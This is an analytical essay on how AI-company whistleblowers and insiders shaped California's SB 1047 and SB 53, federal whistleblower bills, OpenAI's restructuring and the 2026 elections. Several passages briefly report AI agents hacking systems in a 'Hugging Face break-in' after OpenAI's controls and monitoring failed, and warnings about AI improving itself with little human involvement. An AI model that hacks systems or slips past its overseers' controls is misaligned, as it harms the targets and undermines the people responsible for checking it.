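Insiders had a clear effect on the bill's protections for whistleblowers. In early June, the Right to Warn signatories complained that existing laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, while many of AI's dangers were still legal. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opened by quoting the signatories. The committee recommended stronger protections, and legislators added them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told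 The Markup that she had helped strengthen the protections because insiders said punitive agreements had muzzled them.

The official's explanation, the text and the timing all suggest that the insiders influenced the bill's whistleblower provisions. The insiders also met little resistance. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters against the bill but said almost nothing about whistleblowers.

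Insiders then tried to get the whole bill passed. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and legislative leaders that employees would be the first to know if a developer did something seriously unsafe. They pointed out that OpenAI and other companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required, and argued that a law would let the public hold them to it. They dismissed the warning that developers would leave California, noting that OpenAI had threatened to leave the EU over its AI Act but stayed.

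Kokotajlo also claimed that the bill would have prevented the unapproved release of an OpenAI model in India in 2022, or led an employee to report it promptly. This is hard to assess because the bill was mainly about critical harm, and he and Saunders accepted that nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

In September around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting California's AI bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked for companies that opposed the bill. The signatories included Jan Leike and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

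Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he did not mention the employees. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

Newsom's reasons for the veto were closer to those of the bill's opponents. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) had objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI warned that businesses might leave the state, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, urged Newsom not to sign. Eight other House Democrats from California had also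 written against the bill.

Newsom may have reached the same view on his own. He also worried that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones, which is a better argument for a broader bill than for a veto. Whatever his reasons, the employees changed the bill's contents but could not get it signed.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

Twelve days before the veto, four insiders testified to a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. They were Saunders, Margaret Mitchell, Helen Toner and David Evan Harris. Toner had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman, and Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Meta.

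Toner asked for transparency rules, independent audits, more technical experts in government and stronger whistleblower protections. Saunders also wanted protection for employees who warn officials. Harris told the senators they could not rely on companies to regulate themselves.

Eight months later, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican at the hearing, co-sponsored it. The bill would protect people who report weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, a problem very close to the one Saunders had described. The idea may instead have come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, another insider, who had publicly raised the same problem three months before the hearing.

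Grassley had written to Altman six weeks before the hearing, after OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's exit agreements. These dates therefore don't show that the hearing produced the bill. Grassley had also promoted whistleblower laws since the 1980s, and his AI bill borrows heavily from laws for other industries. The complaint about OpenAI probably explains why he turned to AI, and the hearing may have helped the bill gain support from other senators.

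Hearings are also a poor test of influence because senators choose the witnesses. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a licensing system for powerful AI a year earlier, so they already wanted regulation when they invited four people who were likely to support it. The testimony gave them examples and publicity, and may have persuaded less interested colleagues.

The whistleblower bill had not become law by early November 2026, and Congress had not passed the transparency and audit rules that Toner wanted either.

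### From the Right to Warn letter to SB 53

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked companies, not legislators, to change their rules, The Hill reported. California legislators went further than the letter's formal requests by giving some AI employees a legal right to report dangers.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to advise the state on AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Their team published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). In its section on whistleblowers, the team cited the Right to Warn letter and pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The team suggested that policymakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report a broader range of conduct.

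Insiders also reviewed the draft. Its 24 reviewers included Miles Brundage, Toner and Harris, but also Ion Stoica, a computer scientist and company founder who had criticised SB 1047. Reviewers can object to a sentence, but the authors decide whether to change it, so the insiders had access to the draft without control over it.

Legislators then used the academics' work in SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that the bill aimed to carry out the academics' recommendations and quotes their passage about risky but lawful conduct. A reader can therefore trace the idea through public documents from the employees' letter to the law.

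But the academics probably did not give Wiener the idea of protecting whistleblowers, because he had put such protections in SB 53 months before they published their final report. An analysis for California's Senate Judiciary Committee called the need to protect experts who warn of AI risks "clear". *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) shows that in July 2025 the bill's official subject line still mentioned only a public computing project, foundation models and whistleblowers; the detailed rules on what companies must publish came later. The protections more likely passed from the letter to SB 1047 and then to SB 53, and the academics made them easier for Newsom to accept because he had chosen the academics himself.

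Legislators then changed the bill, in large part because of company lobbying. To meet objections, they removed protections for contractors, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let companies keep risk assessments of models used only internally confidential. By comparison, under SB 1047, a developer that spent $500 million on computing power for a model could have been fined up to $50 million if the model caused serious harm.

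Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce still objected to a special whistleblower rule for one industry. They argued that researchers often disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger", so companies would struggle to tell which reports the law covered. This is a real difficulty, but a rule limited to illegal acts would exclude the dangers that the Right to Warn signatories cared about most.

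Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Insiders asked for much the same thing in both years, so their requests cannot explain why he signed the second bill. SB 53 was much milder, and Anthropic supported it, praising its disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The US Senate had also voted 99 to 1 that summer to drop a proposal to block state AI laws.

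SB 53 is still the clearest case of insiders influencing a law. Without them, California might well have passed an AI transparency law, but it would have had much less reason to protect reports about legal conduct.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with whistleblower protections for employees and contractors, according to the California committee's analysis, but the final act has none.

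### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a company that it controlled and that could take money from investors. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, because it hoped to raise money more easily with a conventional structure.

In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Steven Adler, opposed the plan in a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They said the company had used the nonprofit's control to recruit staff who cared about its mission, and that removing this control would betray the mission. Later that month, former employees joined academics and nonprofit leaders in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

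On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The former employees had asked for this in their brief less than a month earlier. But OpenAI credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and did not mention the former employees.

The attorneys general had their own reason to act, because they supervise charities in their states, and they had begun examining the plan before the former employees filed their brief. More than 60 California nonprofits and other groups had been pressing the state to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and Musk was trying to stop the conversion in court. Unlike most of the other opponents, the former employees could describe what OpenAI had told its staff, but any of the others might have been enough to force a change.

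In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a collection of documents and former employees' statements about the company's leadership, safety record and restructuring. The files came out six weeks after OpenAI's reversal, so they could not have caused it, but they may have strengthened the officials' position in later negotiations.

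The attorneys general accepted a revised structure in October. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee kept its authority over the company's models. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission. But OpenAI removed its limit on investors' profits, a change its critics had opposed.

By then, deaths linked to ChatGPT, including a California teenager's suicide, had given the attorneys general another reason to insist on safety conditions. They had written to OpenAI about the deaths in September. The former employees probably helped to preserve the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general could block the deal and had several reasons to use that power.

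### The warnings of autumn 2026

AI company employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Four days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that members of Congress started several new bipartisan efforts on AI in the week after Coxon and others spoke out. The warnings also drew attention to older bills, such as one by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems. Lieu, a Democrat, privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House.

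The timing suggests that the warnings mattered. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and if the incident alone had alarmed Congress, a similar burst of activity might have followed in late July or August. But Congress is usually away for most of August, and OpenAI published its technical report on the incident only two weeks before Coxon resigned, so some members would probably have acted in September anyway.

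Blumenthal and Hawley gave the agents' behaviour as their reason for requesting a vote on their bill for a federal programme to test AI systems. They wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They had introduced the bill a year earlier, so neither the warnings nor the break-in explains why they wrote it.

Hinton also briefed members of Congress. A Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely can easily get a meeting, but Newsom's veto shows that politicians can listen to him and then reject his advice. The briefing would be evidence of influence if members later changed a bill or their votes and gave the briefing as the reason.

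The House did nothing before its six-week recess. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should not smother American innovation. In a post, President Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax. He also mocked industry leaders for wanting regulation that could bankrupt them, so he may have been responding more to Amodei than to Coxon.

Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but the agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Former officials Ben Buchanan and Dean Ball had asked for independent audits in May, but they wanted Congress to require them. Anthropic and OpenAI had also already promised to give outside evaluators more access.

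The New York City Council heard from Coxon and other insiders on 5 October. This gave them publicity, but a city has little power over how companies train AI models. Congress or a federal agency could do far more.

California took the strongest official action when its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident. The incident was clearly the main cause of the suit, but he also blamed the company's culture, as David Robinson had when he resigned from OpenAI in October.

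Insiders had more effect on how politicians understood the break-in. The incident showed that OpenAI's controls had failed, but not whether managers had known about the problem. The 20 House Democrats who wrote to Altman in late October could cite employees' reported warnings to executives about poor monitoring. Without the insiders, OpenAI could more easily have presented the break-in as an unforeseeable mistake.

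### AI politics after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to their 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

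The exit poll is weak evidence of insiders' influence, because it combined AI with data centres. A voter worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, and almost all of them were negative.

Voters approved more than 30 local measures restricting data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some changed approval or zoning rules rather than banning construction. The institute favours light regulation, but its figures are a good reason not to treat the measures as a national vote on AI.

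In an NBC poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The insiders' warnings may have contributed to this view, though NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* links the growing concern to data centres and AI-enabled hacking.

Companies and investors also spent heavily on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded partly by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Public First, a rival network funded partly by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million to support candidates who wanted stricter rules.

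Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85 per cent), compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that voters preferred light regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks mostly stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections after fighting over the primaries. It also describes a strong national swing towards Democrats, which helped many candidates whatever their views on AI.

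The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and had worked at the data company Palantir. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him in a Democratic primary in June, which he lost. The day before the vote, WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reported that the advertising seemed mainly to have made him better known.

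Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. So did Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law. The new House will therefore have a member, Wiener, who has already turned insiders' proposals into state law, although company money helped elect him.

The new Democratic majorities do not guarantee a federal law. Even if every Democrat agrees, most bills will need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a Trump veto will take about 31 more votes than the Democrats have in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Democrats may start with investigations, which don't need Trump's approval. Their plans include investigating the safety incidents that AI companies have disclosed.

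Lawmakers also disagree about how to organise the work. Some incoming House committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it could take issues away from their own committees. AI safety must also compete for attention with a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the sale of advanced chips to China. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members and plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

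The proposal closest to the insiders' autumn warnings is a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act by Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Coxon and Evan Hubinger had both warned about such self-improvement. Trahan has relied on an insider before, when she and Elizabeth Warren questioned Altman about the early GPT-4 test in India. But Anthropic had also written publicly about AI improving itself, so she could have got the idea from the company. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by early December.

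### Do insiders narrow the agenda?

Some critics argue that insiders draw politicians' attention to extinction and away from people AI is already harming. Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors made this argument about the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. California's policies partly support it. Newsom's advisers left out AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover 60 separate suicides to which a chatbot contributed, because they would not be a single incident.

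Legislators can deal with more than one kind of harm. In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks. Two weeks after he signed SB 53, he signed a law requiring safeguards for companion chatbots, including steps to prevent suicide. In the 2026 elections, data centres received far more attention than the risk of human extinction.

There is also evidence that the public can worry about both catastrophic and immediate harms from AI. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Congress has limited time, though, and the experiments don't rule out that catastrophic risks take some of its attention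 away from immediate harms.

Insiders have different concerns. Mitchell testified beside Saunders in 2024, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising. The Right to Warn signatories listed inequality, manipulation and misinformation among the risks. Politicians can draw on all of these warnings, so if they act only on the most extreme ones, that is partly their choice.

Critics also object that the warnings help AI companies. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would hurt smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable when the company that called for a slowdown also funds political groups. But 37 people who signed the statement supporting SB 1047 were opposing their own employers' position. SB 53 does not fit the accusation either, because it puts its heaviest duties on large companies, and business groups complained that it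 required too little of small developers.

A more plausible worry is that companies support only the insiders' mildest proposals. Anthropic said SB 53 would require practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a law changes little for the leading companies, though it can stop them from quietly abandoning those practices when competition gets harder. Lawmakers removed the proposals that would have burdened the companies more, such as independent audits and much larger fines.

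### Verdicts on the five episodes

| Episode | What officials or the company did | Best evidence for insiders' influence | Main rival causes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Legislators strengthened whistleblower protections; Newsom vetoed the bill | The committee chair said insiders' complaints were her reason | Company and political opposition explain the veto better | Strong influence on the text, but the bill failed |
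| Senate hearing and federal whistleblower bill, 2024 to 2026 | Grassley introduced a bill, which had not passed by early November 2026 | Grassley's letter about OpenAI's agreements, and the bill's protection for reports of weak security | Grassley's long interest in whistleblowers | Moderate influence on the bill; the hearing itself probably added little |
| Right to Warn letter to SB 53, 2024 to 2025 | California protected some reports of lawful but dangerous conduct | Public documents connect the letter with the law | A milder bill and Anthropic's support explain why Newsom signed | The strongest case, though lobbying weakened the law |
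| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | OpenAI kept nonprofit control and accepted safety conditions | Former employees asked for nonprofit control weeks before OpenAI's reversal | The attorneys general, other nonprofits and Musk's lawsuit | Probably helped, but may not have been necessary |
| July to December 2026 | Members of Congress promoted new and old proposals, companies signed a voluntary accord, and California sued OpenAI | Bipartisan activity after the September warnings, and House Democrats' questions about ignored warnings | The agent incidents, company money, data centres and the swing to Democrats | Clear influence on public debate, but no federal law by early December |
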